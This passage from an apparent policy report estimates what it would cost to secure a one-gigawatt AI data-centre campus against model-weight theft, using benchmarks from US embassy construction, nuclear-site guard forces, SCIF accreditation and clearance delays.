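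Construction of the 22 embassies took just over 36 months on average. The first 18 took 36.7 months including design, compared with 69.4 months for embassies finished between 1986 and 1991. Accreditation then takes about 60 days, during which inspectors check the mechanical, electrical and security systems before anyone moves in. An AI company could not simply adopt the embassy schedule, because three years is long relative to the useful life of an accelerator.

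### Running costs

The department at first expected its new embassies to cost little more to run than the old ones. GAO compared seven posts before and after they moved and found that annual operations and maintenance costs had risen by $894,000 on average. It estimated that the increase for all 201 embassies then planned would be at least $111 million a year, and possibly several times that.

Complicated equipment accounted for some of the extra cost. In Tunis, none of the maintenance staff could service the new systems, so the embassy created ten more positions. The embassy in Yerevan used $80,000 of air filters in its first year. The post in Cape Town expected to pay about $29,000 a year for one cleared American to watch the cleaners in its restricted areas. This is a small example of the escort rule in the SL5 draft.

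Much of the increase in running costs had little to do with security. The new buildings were larger, with modern air conditioning and big gardens to water. At the Phnom Penh embassy, the annual electricity bill rose from about $200,000 to at least $1.14 million, partly because local power was expensive. An AI campus already pays for far more cooling than an embassy needs, so these increases are a poor guide to what its security would cost to run.

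GAO cites a National Research Council recommendation that owners spend 2 to 4% of a building's replacement value on maintenance each year. For $1 billion of secure construction at the reference campus, that would add $20 million to $40 million a year to the $130 million given by the capital recovery factor. The lower end seems more likely because the package is mostly walls, and concrete needs little maintenance, although alarms, door seals and filters need a lot.

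Poor maintenance also adds to the cost. In 2021 GAO found that a fifth of the buildings and equipment the department considered critical to its mission were in poor condition, and the department later reported a maintenance backlog of $3 billion. Some damage is hard to see. A shielded room with a damaged door seal may leak even though it looks normal.

The construction totals are almost no use for estimating guard costs, because the department pays guards from other budgets. Many embassy guards are also local people paid local wages, which would not indicate pay in Texas or Tennessee, so the nuclear guard forces remain the better benchmark. The building programme does show that adding guards can bring a hidden cost for housing. After the 2012 attack on US facilities in Benghazi, the department sought new Marine detachments at 35 posts, and housing for Marines helped push construction contracts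 over budget in Monterrey, Mbabane and Vientiane.

### The bugged embassy in Moscow

The most famous failure of construction security happened before this programme began. In 1979 the United States started building a new embassy office in Moscow with Soviet workers. A Soviet contractor cast the concrete sections off site, where American inspectors could not watch. In 1985 the Americans stopped work after finding listening devices built into the structure.

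Removing the devices one by one would not have worked, because they were inside the concrete and nobody could be sure of finding them all. After years of argument over whether to demolish the building, the government replaced its top two floors with four secure ones, using American workers and materials shipped from the United States. The embassy opened in 2000. The reconstruction is widely reported to have cost about $240 million, enough to pay for more than three of the embassies the department finished over the next five years.

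An AI campus could face a similar choice. Each of the eight to ten buildings on the reference campus would cost $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion without its servers. Surveillance of the builders across the whole site might cost $200 million to $560 million, using the lower of the two labour estimates for classified space. Counting only construction costs, the surveillance would break even if it reduced the chance of having to replace one building by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points.

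That threshold is quite high, and American contractors, unlike the Soviet ones, are not controlled by a hostile state. But the calculation leaves out the harm from devices that nobody finds, which is the outcome a spy wants. It also leaves out delays, such as the 15 years that the Moscow building stood unfinished or unusable.

The more likely route into a US campus is through equipment that arrives already assembled. The glass outer wall of the embassy in Jakarta gives an idea of what it costs to control one large component. After its security staff raised questions about the design, the department paid $13.3 million for a dedicated facility in the United States to make the wall securely, $3 million for cleared Americans to install parts of it, and $2.2 million for a redesign that took 180 days. The same control over every transformer, chiller and air handler would be enormously expensive,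 so random inspection looks more realistic for most of the plant.

### What applies to a campus in the United States

Much of what an embassy does has no equivalent at an AI campus. An embassy has to receive the public, stay close to foreign ministries and house several agencies with different needs. Its contractors have to get materials through foreign customs, which caused frequent month-long delays in Conakry and Luanda. They also have to train local workers or fly in others. The Corps's worksheet also uses higher costs for building abroad. The table lists the main items in an embassy's extra cost, and the last column is a judgement.

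| Item | Would a US campus pay for it? |
|---|---|
| 100-foot setback | Yes, but land is cheap compared with the buildings |
| Vehicle barriers, perimeter and entry buildings | Yes, according to the length of fence and number of gates |
| Blast-resistant structure | Partly; distance is cheaper, and computer halls need few windows |
| Shielding against electronic surveillance | Yes |
| Cleared workers and site security | Yes, without foreign travel and housing |
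| Secure shipping and foreign customs | Mostly no, though imported equipment still needs inspection |
| Public areas, staff housing and agency-specific offices | No |

The setback is the best value of the measures listed. An embassy office 200 feet square covers about an acre, and a 100-foot setback on every side raises the land it needs to 3.7 acres. A campus building of 500,000 square feet covers 11.5 acres, and the same setback raises that to 19. Ten separate buildings would need about 74 extra acres, which would cost about $15 million at an assumed $200,000 an acre. Many sites already have that much empty land. The distance also makes it harder to pick up stray signals from outside the fence.

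Cost per person is the wrong unit for a computer hall, because hardly anyone works there. The embassy in Tunis would cost about $1.3 million per person at today's prices. At that rate, a campus with 500 permanent staff would need $650 million of secure buildings, whereas pricing 5 million square feet at three times the cost of an ordinary office gives $6 billion. The per-person figure might serve as a ceiling for the researchers' offices, where the things to protect are people and documents.

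As with the Corps's factors, the base cost matters. The department's ratio of three times the cost of an ordinary office and GlobeSt's ratio of four to five times nearly agree in dollars. GlobeSt's figures imply an extra $300 to $400 per square foot in 2002, or about $690 to $910 today. The department's ratio, applied to an office price of $400 per square foot, gives an extra $800. Most of the gap between the ratios probably comes from GlobeSt's low figure of $100 for an ordinary office.

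Both results fall between $600 and $1,080, the Corps's range of extra costs for large secure spaces in the United States, assuming the same office price. The embassy figures include foreign construction and blast protection, which a campus would mostly avoid, so they don't justify going above that range. The two are alternative estimates, because adding an embassy premium to the Corps's factors would count shielding and cleared labour twice.

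## A worked estimate for a one-gigawatt campus

One formula can combine the unit costs from nuclear sites and classified buildings into a yearly cost of protecting the reference campus:

$$A = Nc + Y + k(P + H)$$

*A* is the annual protection cost. *N* is the number of officers and *c* is the yearly cost of each. *Y* covers other recurring costs, such as security systems, vetting, escorts, planning and upkeep. *P* is the one-off cost of the perimeter, and *H* is the one-off cost of hardened floor space. The capital recovery factor *k* converts both to yearly costs. For construction, *k* is 0.13, the value Epoch AI uses for buildings. For shielded racks, *k* is 0.24, its value for servers, on the assumption that the owner replaces racks and servers together. The formula leaves out delay and overruns.

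### Inputs for three cases

In the enclave case, the owner hardens the computer halls in one of the campus's ten buildings, which hold a tenth of the computing. Fifty officers are enough to keep ten armed responders, the minimum at a commercial nuclear plant, on duty around the clock. The campus's ordinary guards still staff its gates.

In the all-halls case, the whole campus trains protected models, so the owner hardens every computer hall. The guard force of 275 officers matches the average for the eight main US nuclear weapons sites. The halls cover 1 million square feet, or 125 square feet for each of the 8,000 racks. This is more than the earlier minimum of 400,000 square feet because it allows for looser packing.

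The extreme case is deliberately excessive. It assumes hardening for all 5 million square feet of buildings, five miles of perimeter at the highest price derived from the Y-12 uranium plant, and a doubled guard force.

| Input | Enclave | All halls | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 50 | 275 | 550 |
| Cost per officer | $313,000 | $313,000 | $313,000 |
| Security systems, per dollar of guards | $0.36 | $0.36 | $0.36 |
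| People vetted | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Vetting and searches for listening devices, per person | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Extra staff for escorts and the two-person rule | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| Cost per extra employee | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Planning and testing, on top of the yearly items above | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Secured perimeter | 0.7 miles | 2.5 miles | 5 miles |
| Cost per mile | $60 million | $60 million | $290 million |
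| Separate counter-drone equipment | – | – | $100 million |
| Hardened floor area, square feet | 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| Extra cost per square foot | $1,080 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Electrical and mechanical work affected | $0.97 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Increase in the cost of that work | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Shielded racks | 800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Shielding per rack | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
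| Yearly upkeep, as a share of construction cost | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Some of these inputs are guesses. The $24,000 per person for vetting and searches is ten times what the nuclear weapons programme spends, to allow for background investigations and a greater worry about spies. The all-halls case adds 200 staff, on the assumption that 200 of the 500 permanent employees work inside the halls and that each needs a second person present. The $50,000 for shielding a rack to the standard in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is a placeholder.

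The figure of $1,080 per square foot for hardened space is probably too high, because it comes from the most expensive large US case in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' cost model. In the enclave and all-halls cases, the perimeter price is $60 million per mile for a developer building on open land, about a fifth of the highest Y-12 price.

### Results

Amounts in the next table are in millions of dollars, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The shares give protection costs as a fraction of the campus's $38 billion capital cost and $8.5 billion annual cost, which exclude these measures.

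| Yearly cost | Enclave | All halls | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 16 | 86 | 172 |
| Security systems | 6 | 31 | 62 |
| Vetting and searches | 5 | 24 | 48 |
| Escorts and second people | 3 | 30 | 75 |
| Planning and testing | 4 | 24 | 50 |
| Upkeep | 4 | 34 | 158 |
| Perimeter and hardened space, × 0.13 | 26 | 223 | 1,030 |
| Shielded racks, × 0.24 | 10 | 96 | 288 |
| **Total per year** | **73** | **548** | **1,883** |
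| Share of annual cost | 0.9% | 6.5% | 22% |
| **One-off cost** | **239** | **2,115** | **9,120** |
| Share of capital cost | 0.6% | 5.6% | 24% |

In the terms of the formula, the all-halls total is:

$$\underbrace{\$86\text{M}}_{Nc} + \underbrace{\$143\text{M}}_{Y} + \underbrace{\$223\text{M} + \$96\text{M}}_{k(P+H)} = \$548\ \text{million a year}$$

Construction and racks make up more than half of the total. Guards account for 16%, or about a quarter when their equipment and planning are included. The pattern is stronger in the extreme case, where guards account for 9%.

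The extreme case costs $1.3 billion a year more than the all-halls case, and nearly half of the difference comes from hardening five times as much floor area. Much of that area would hold offices, storage, and electrical and cooling equipment, with no model weights. An owner might want to protect the equipment from sabotage, but shielding it to contain stray radio signals would do little to prevent that.

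The consultancy McKinsey expects about 15% of investment in AI data centres to go to land, materials and site development, which would be $5.7 billion on the reference campus. In the extreme case, protection alone would cost more than that, at $9.1 billion.

Putting the buildings underground would cost still more. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes the owner of a Kansas bunker company as saying that a nuclear-hardened underground data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. He sells bunkers, so he is not a neutral source. If the underground premium is $1,000 per square foot on top of the shielding, 5 million square feet would add $5 billion. The extreme case would then cost about $2.6 billion a year, or 31% of the annual cost of the campus.

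### Comparison with the nuclear weapons programme

These results depend on many assumptions, so it helps to compare the campus's annual cost with actual security budgets. The figures below are from the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 request.

| Security budget | Amount | Share of the campus's $8.5 billion annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | $103 million | 1.2% |
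| Protective forces at all US nuclear weapons sites | $689 million | 8% |
| The whole Defense Nuclear Security programme | $1,306 million | 15% |

No plausible number of guards would dominate the budget of a gigawatt campus. Stationing a force there as large as the one that guards the entire US nuclear weapons complex, more than 2,200 officers, would add 8% to the campus's other costs. Spending the $1.41 billion that the Department plans for the whole programme in 2031 would add 17%.

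The comparison is less reassuring about buildings, because the security programme pays for some construction, such as the new perimeter at Y-12, but the thick walls and vaults at nuclear sites mostly come out of other budgets. The 15% would therefore not pay to rebuild the weapons complex's security from scratch.

The comparison is still useful for checking the recurring costs. Excluding upkeep and construction, the all-halls case costs $195 million a year, nearly twice Livermore's security budget and close to the rough estimate of $200 million for a site with weapons-usable material. That seems generous for a campus with no plutonium. The same items cost $407 million in the extreme case, about four times Livermore's budget.

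### Other published estimates

The few published estimates for AI data centres come mostly from people who sell security. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* quotes John Bekisz of the consultancy Guidepost Solutions, who says advanced security can cost as much as 5% of construction. Guidepost Solutions' *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* repeats the same estimate.

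Forbes estimated a market of up to $150 billion for security firms by multiplying the 5% by a construction cost of $12 million per megawatt and by the 250 gigawatts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he will need. That is $600 million per gigawatt, or 1.6% of the reference campus's capital cost. Applying Epoch's factor gives $78 million a year, excluding guards' wages.

The one-off cost in the all-halls case is three and a half times that. Most of the gap is probably because the two figures cover different purchases. Bekisz told Jones that data centres are installing blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. These mainly protect against break-ins and explosives. About 93% of the all-halls one-off cost pays for secure construction and shielding, chiefly to stop covert theft. The other $150 million, or 1.25% of the facility cost, pays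 for the perimeter. That share happens to fall within the 1 to 1.5% that Dunton's rule of thumb allows for all physical security.

Even $150 million may be too high an estimate for the perimeter. A vice president of the security firm IronSite told Forbes that fencing, gatehouses, vehicle barriers and related measures can cost $5 million to $20 million, even at smaller sites. A commercial fence does not have to satisfy a nuclear regulator, and it presumably has fewer sensors and weaker barriers. But if an owner could get adequate protection for $20 million instead of $150 million, the all-halls total would fall by only about $20 million a year.

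Forbes also reports that counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the "low millions". The extreme case allows $100 million, based on government spending to protect warhead convoys. US law may explain much of the difference, because it lets private owners detect drones but not stop them.

### Smaller and larger campuses

The number of racks and the area of hardened floor grow roughly in proportion to a site's computing capacity, but if the site's shape and density stay the same, its perimeter grows only with the square root of capacity. The number of guards is harder to predict. The calculation below assumes that it also grows with the square root of capacity, which gives 87 officers at 100 megawatts and 615 at 5 gigawatts.

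The next table applies this to the all-halls case, at the same annual cost per megawatt for every campus.

| | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, their systems and planning, and the perimeter | $49 million | $156 million | $349 million |
| Hardened space, racks, vetting and escorts | $39 million | $392 million | $1,962 million |
| Total protection per year | $89 million | $548 million | $2,311 million |
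| Annual cost of the site | $850 million | $8.5 billion | $42.5 billion |
| Protection as a share of annual cost | 10.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% |

Protection takes nearly twice as large a share of the annual budget at 100 megawatts as at 5 gigawatts. Beyond a gigawatt the share falls only slightly, because the costs of hardened space, racks and staff grow in proportion to the computing. On these assumptions, those costs are 4.6% of the annual budget at any size, so the total share cannot fall below that.

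A small site could also cost more per megawatt to run, which would reduce protection's share of the cost. Epoch based its gigawatt model on an earlier 100-megawatt model in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a comparison of American and Emirati costs by the research organisation GovAI. At the earlier model's $10.8 million per megawatt, protection would be 8.2% of the annual cost. But much of the difference between the models comes from the earlier one's older servers and prices, so 10% is probably closer for a site built now.

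The burden on a small site looks even heavier when compared with construction costs alone. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, cites an estimate of $10.7 million per megawatt for building a data centre in 2025, or $1.07 billion for 100 megawatts before servers. One-off protection for a site that size costs $244 million, equal to nearly a quarter of the construction cost.

Fence length has little effect on the annual cost of the largest sites. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will cover about four times the area of Central Park, according to Fortune (2026). If it were square, its perimeter would be about nine miles, compared with the 5.6 miles assumed in the calculation for a 5-gigawatt campus. The extra distance would add about $30 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the annual cost of a campus that size.

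### Ten sites instead of one

A company might prefer ten 100-megawatt sites to a single one-gigawatt campus. Stein (2026), in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, argues that cheap drones have turned concentration from a cost advantage into a security risk. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, want governments to prioritize geographic dispersion.

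With the figures above, protecting ten small sites would cost about $886 million a year, $337 million more than protecting a single campus. The company would need about 870 officers instead of 275 and nearly eight miles of secured perimeter instead of two and a half. The hardened floor area would stay the same. Protection would rise from 6.5% to 10.4% of the combined annual cost, assuming the sites' other running costs would be no higher than the single campus's.

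That may underestimate the number of guards needed, because a smaller site does not face a smaller team of attackers. If every site needed the full 275 officers, the company would employ 2,750, more than the roughly 2,200 at all US nuclear weapons sites combined. Protection would then cost about $1.8 billion a year, or 21%.

Whether dispersion is worth the money depends on the threat, but it could be worthwhile against sabotage. Running the gigawatt campus costs about $23 million a day, and an attack that closes one of ten sites leaves 90% of the computing available. If lost computing is valued at its cost, the extra $337 million breaks even if dispersion saves the company from an average of 16 days of complete shutdown a year. That is roughly a two-month shutdown every four years, which seems a lot to expect in peacetime but not in a war. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the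 Gulf still affected its services more than a month later, according to Forbes, and customer refunds cost an estimated $150 million.

But dispersion makes theft easier. If all ten sites hold the same model, a spy needs to get into only one of them. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one site loses them is:

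$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

The ten sites would also employ more people with access, and every link between the sites would need protection. A company could get some of both benefits by keeping its most valuable models at one hardened site and spreading less sensitive work over the other nine. Protecting the hardened site would cost about $89 million a year, and commercial security could be enough for the others. This only works if the valuable models need no more than 100 megawatts, and a company training its largest model may want to use the whole gigawatt.

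### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time in the all-halls case shows where better information would help. The ranges below are judgements, and the ranking depends on them.

| Rank | Input | Low value | High value | Protection as a share of annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardened floor area | 400,000 square feet | 5 million square feet | 5.3% to 14.1% |
| 2 | Shielding per rack | None | $150,000 | 5.3% to 8.7% |
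| 3 | Extra cost per square foot | $390, unshielded | $2,080, shielded and underground | 5.2% to 8.2% |
| 4 | Officers | 50 | 550 | 5.2% to 8.0% |
| 5 | Perimeter | $20 million | $1.45 billion | 6.2% to 8.7% |
| 6 | Increase in electrical and mechanical work | None | 10% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| 7 | Extra staff | 50 | 500 | 6.2% to 7.1% |
| 8 | Vetting and searches, per person | $2,400 | $48,000 | 6.2% to 6.8% |

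The range for floor area is more than two and a half times as wide as any other. Floor area also multiplies the price per square foot, so an expensive standard adds little to the total cost unless it covers a large area. An owner could save more by moving the secure boundary from the outer walls of the buildings to the walls of the halls than by negotiating shielding prices for months.

The inputs ranked second to fifth are too close together for their order to mean much. Rack shielding is the least certain of them, because its price is invented and the product may not exist at this scale. If the SL5 Task Force decides that a shielded room is enough, the owner saves $96 million a year, more than the cost of the 275 guards.

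Technology might reduce the number of officers a little, but the campus still needs people to stop any intruder a robot detects. Fortune reports that Spot, a robot dog that some data centres use for patrols, costs $175,000 to $300,000, and that its maker expects it to pay for itself within two years. That implies each robot saves roughly $90,000 to $150,000 a year, less than half the cost of one nuclear-standard officer.

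Protection's share of the total also depends on the cost of the campus itself. If servers last three years, Epoch puts the campus's annual cost at $13 billion, and protection in the all-halls case falls to about 5% of that, even after allowing for more frequent replacement of the shielded racks. If they last seven years, the annual cost is $7 billion and the share rises to nearly 8%. Three years is a common assumption; ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses it to cost a 400-megawatt data centre modelled on Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. At Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, the $2.1 billion of one-off protection would be about 4% of the capital cost.

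## What could make protection a major cost

The all-halls case comes to 6.5% of the reference campus's annual cost, assuming that the campus opens on time, the access rules slow nobody down and the walls cost what the owner budgeted. The benchmarks are little help in estimating the cost of a late opening, because a late embassy or uranium plant doesn't have $26 billion of computers ageing inside it.

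### An idle campus

If the servers are installed and the owner can't switch them on, the campus saves its electricity bill and not much else. On Epoch AI's figures, that leaves:

$$\frac{\$8.5\ \text{billion} - \$0.59\ \text{billion}}{12} \approx \$0.66\ \text{billion a month}$$

One idle month would cost more than six years of security at Lawrence Livermore and more than a year of protection in the all-halls case.

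The servers account for about $520 million of that monthly cost. An owner who knows that approval will be late can put off buying them, and the finished but empty campus then costs only about $140 million a month. The $0.66 billion figure is therefore an upper bound for a foreseeable delay. Even $140 million is probably too high, because Epoch's recovery factor covers wear as well as financing, and an unused building wears slowly. But a company may have ordered its accelerators long in advance, and an unexpected delay costs the full $0.66 billion a month.

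The owner could also run ordinary work on the campus while waiting, since the SL5 draft's rules apply only to models the company designates. That would recover much of the loss, but it would also let unvetted technicians into the halls, which inspectors might then want to search again.

These sums are based on what the computing costs. A company that expects to earn more than that from it, or fears that a rival will train a better model first, would lose more.

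### How long accreditation takes

Nobody seems to publish an average time for accrediting a SCIF. A draft amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) calls for a report giving the average, every request pending for more than 30 days, and the main causes of delay. This suggests that the figures are not easy to find.

Trade sources give rough timelines for secure facilities. Area Development puts accreditation at 12 to 18 months and warns that new standards could double it. Adamo Security says even the smallest projects rarely go from bidding to move-in within six months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a proposal for facilities that small companies could rent, describes building one's own as "a multiyear endeavor". These figures aren't directly comparable, because Adamo's includes construction and Area Development doesn't specify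 when its 12 to 18 months begin.

Much of the process can run alongside construction. According to *SCIF and SAPF Construction* (2022), a briefing from the US Navy's construction command, NAVFAC, the accrediting official must approve a project's security plan before the Navy awards the building contract. If the official follows the work from then on, the wait after construction could be closer to the 60 days that a new embassy needs.

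The table shows the cost of several possible waits. The last two columns spread the cost over the life of the campus, using Epoch's factor of 0.13 for buildings.

| Wait after completion | Cost with servers installed | Cost with servers not yet bought | Share of annual cost, installed | Share of annual cost, not yet bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion | 2% | 0.4% |
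| 12 months | $7.9 billion | $1.7 billion | 12% | 3% |
| 18 months | $11.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 18% | 4% |
| 36 months | $23.7 billion | $5.0 billion | 36% | 8% |

The bottom row shows the worst combination, since no sensible owner would leave servers idle for three years. The top row is more realistic. Inspectors should see the halls before the servers arrive, because doing a two-month inspection first would save about $1 billion.

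A company also can't apply for accreditation on its own. ODNI's *Report on Common Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility* (2020) explains that every SCIF needs a sponsoring government agency, and that a contractor's accreditation depends on a specific classified contract. ODNI reasoned that each contract needs different safeguards, and that inspectors shouldn't spend time on space no agency has asked for. An AI company training a model for its own use might have no such contract, and would then have to find a sponsor or certify itself. The SL5 draft leaves open how much assurance self-certification would give.

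### How long vetting takes

ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, reports that an initial Top Secret clearance for someone in industry now takes 243 days on average. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

It is harder to establish whether clearances are getting faster. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that investigations for the most sensitive jobs fell from 157 days to 60, but this covers only the investigation stage and the fastest 90% of cases. GAO found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The data are also unreliable. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, that the council reported 104 days for Secret clearances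 in one quarter, then three months later gave 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change. Eight months seems a fair planning figure for Top Secret.

Staff who need access to compartmented intelligence may face further delay. At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, a contractors' representative complained about the separate process of nominating staff for that access, which had not improved in over a year.

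An owner should hire permanent staff early so that the finished campus doesn't sit idle waiting for them. At $150,000 a year, an employee who does nothing useful for 243 days costs $100,000, so hiring all 500 eight months early would cost $50 million. Leaving the finished campus idle for eight months until they could start would cost about $5.3 billion.

Some staff could start before their vetting is finished. The council estimates that about 80% of people in government vetting can begin work after a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. A new technician at an AI campus could perhaps work outside the Red Zone in the meantime, or inside it with an escort.

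Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the AI industry. She also argues that companies can't staff this work entirely with US citizens, because many of their technical staff are foreign and some of them are irreplaceable. Early hiring does not help with that, so a company would need another way to vet foreign staff.

### What the staffing rules cost

The all-halls case already includes the cost of 200 second people in the halls, but it has no separate allowance for escorting outside technicians or for the higher pay that vetted staff may demand. The next table adds both, using guesses for all the inputs: $150,000 per employee, as before; 300 outside technicians on site at a typical time; one escort for every three technicians; and a 20% increase in pay due to vetting.

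| Rule | Extra people | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Second person in the halls | 200 | $30 million |
| Escorts for outside technicians | 100 | $15 million |
| 20% more pay for all 800 employees | – | $24 million |
| Total | 300 | $69 million |

The total is 0.8% of the campus's annual cost, and would still be under 2% if it doubled. The draft's rule that two people be present at all times could also mean that every building needs two people on duty around the clock, even when nothing has broken. Ten buildings would need about 100 people, and a campus with 500 permanent staff probably has most of those 100 on shift already.

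Slower repairs could easily cost more than the wages. Each 1% of computing the campus loses costs about $79 million a year, net of the electricity saved. If 2% of the racks are normally waiting for repair, and the wait doubles because a technician first has to find a partner and an escort, the campus would lose another 2% of its computing, or $158 million a year. Hiring more escorts than seem necessary would reduce that risk at a comparatively low cost.

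The rules for researchers are the hardest to price. Thiergart expects the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes, where people learn only what their own task requires, to have "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company. She gives no figure, but if compartmentalisation made the work done on the campus 6.5% less productive, the loss would equal the entire cost of protection in the all-halls case. Forbidding researchers to discuss results with the team next door could change how the whole company works, and so disrupt them far more than a good shielded door would.

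### The Uranium Processing Facility

Construction budgets for secure sites have a bad reputation, in large part because of the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, which will process enriched uranium for warheads and naval fuel. The early estimates in the table come from GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2013) and the later ones from GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025).

| Year of estimate | Estimated cost | Expected start of operations |
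|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion | 2012 |
| 2007 | $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion | 2018 |
| 2010 | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion | 2022 |
| 2012, with less in the building | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion | 2023 |
| 2018 | $6.5 billion | 2026 |
| 2024 | $10.35 billion | 2034 |

The expected end of construction has moved from December 2025 to January 2032. With later inflation included, the top of the 2004 range would have been $1.3 billion, so the cost has grown about eightfold, even though the facility no longer includes laboratory, assembly and machining work. NNSA has 70% confidence in the present figure. It had 85% confidence in the 2018 figure, which was too low by nearly $4 billion.

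NNSA based its first estimate on the cost per square foot of a uranium storage building next door, plus 25%. The estimate went wrong because the storage building's own cost then rose from $321 million to $527 million, and because a factory needs far more utilities and electricity than a warehouse. Pricing a computer hall from the cost of secure offices risks a similar error, and the 5% allowance for electrical and mechanical work in the all-halls case may be too small.

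GAO doesn't break down the causes of the growth, but its account suggests that security contributed little. NNSA officials cited changes in security policy as one reason for the storage building's increase, along with strict quality requirements for nuclear construction. Security could account for at most the full increase, which was 64%. The processing facility's early growth came mostly from NNSA badly underestimating the nuclear work.

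Slow funding was another factor. In 2011 the Army Corps of Engineers estimated the cost at $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion if Congress provided money as the work required it, and at $10.3 billion to $11.6 billion if funding stayed between $200 million and $500 million a year. The slower schedule would have kept managers and engineers on the payroll for another 12 years. An AI company that can afford a $38 billion campus should be able to avoid that delay.

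After 2018, costs rose for more ordinary reasons. The reviews GAO describes attributed the increase to poor contractor performance, the pandemic, scarce labour, more expensive supplies and late warnings about the budget. Poorly sequenced subcontracts alone added about $770 million. None of these is itself a security cost, though clearance rules may have worsened the labour shortage. ENR reports that the main building's budget rose from about $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion and a salvage building's from $1.18 billion to $2.25 billion, which together account for almost all of the increase.

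The facility's overrun is not unusual. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that nine of the National Nuclear Security Administration's 16 major projects under construction had overrun by at least 20% or were expected to. Embassy construction contracts, by comparison, grew by less than 7%.

A 20% overrun on construction and racks would raise protection in the all-halls case from 6.5% to 7.2% of the campus's annual cost. A 60% overrun, roughly the processing facility's since 2018, would raise it to 8.7%. The share would reach 33% only with the facility's full eightfold cost growth, and a campus, unlike the facility, would not process uranium.

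An overrun that delays the opening is more dangerous. NNSA expects to spend about $463 million, or roughly $4 million a month, to keep an old uranium building running until 2035 because its replacement is late. A delay at the reference campus could cost more than 150 times as much per month. A security office used to nuclear projects may underestimate the cost of delays caused by its caution.

### Adding protection later

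An owner could avoid the up-front cost by building an ordinary campus and hardening it if the threat grows. IAPS claims that building security in early is cheaper, but gives no figure. The claim is plausible, since Area Development warns that some contractors will have to strip old SCIFs back to the shell to add shielding. But nobody seems to have compared the cost of building security in from the start with the cost of adding it later to the same building.

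The Uranium Processing Facility is one example of what a late change can cost, although the change had nothing to do with security. In 2012 the contractor found that the planned equipment would not fit and that the roof had to be raised 13 feet. The change cost about $540 million, even though construction of the building had not begun. The project team had known of the risk and estimated its cost at about $80 million.

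On a working campus, leaving one of ten buildings idle with its servers installed costs about $66 million a month. A six-month retrofit would therefore lose nearly $400 million of computing, more than the $239 million it costs to harden one building from the start in the enclave case, including the fence. Retrofitting all ten buildings in turn would lose about $4.0 billion of computing, on top of the $2.1 billion for the work.

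Ignoring interest, and assuming that the work itself costs the same either way, the owner should build protection in if the chance of needing it is greater than:

$$\frac{\$2.1\ \text{billion}}{\$2.1\ \text{billion} + \$4.0\ \text{billion}} \approx 35\%$$

The answer changes if the owner waits until the servers are due for replacement. The threshold rises to about 72%, because the halls would be empty for a while anyway and six months without servers costs only about $83 million per building. Waiting also gives the SL5 Task Force time to finish its standard, so the owner is less likely to shield the halls to the wrong specification.

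The best compromise is probably to build in whatever would be hardest to add later, such as space for power filters, floors that can carry heavier racks and walls with few openings. The Moscow embassy showed that watching the builders can't be left until later either.

### Who would pay

IAPS points out that private firms are likely to spend too little on protection because some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on competitors. As an invented example, suppose that a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else another $5 billion, and that protection cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. On average, protection would then save the company $400 million a year and society as a whole, including the company, $800 million. It costs $548 million a year in the all-halls case, so it would be worth buying for society but not for the company.

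Governments could cover the difference with money or favours. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says closing the gaps in security would take substantial investment, which could mean $2 billion or $20 billion. If a government paid the full all-halls cost at ten campuses, it would spend about $5.5 billion a year, more than four times what the US weapons programme has requested for guards, security systems and vetting in 2027.

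Thiergart suggests rewarding secure companies with access to cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour would save the campus about $71 million a year, so electricity would have to be nearly free for the savings to cover the all-halls case. An exemption that let a campus open one month earlier, with its servers ready, would be worth much more, about $0.66 billion, and the government would not have to fund it.

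The division of costs between government and company is unsettled even for ordinary defence contractors. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a new government programme to supply mobile SCIFs and notes that it is still unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them.

### How the cost looks to a company

The table combines this section's costs, in millions of dollars a year, for a project that goes well and one that goes badly.

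| Cost | Goes well | Goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| All-halls case | 548 | 548 |
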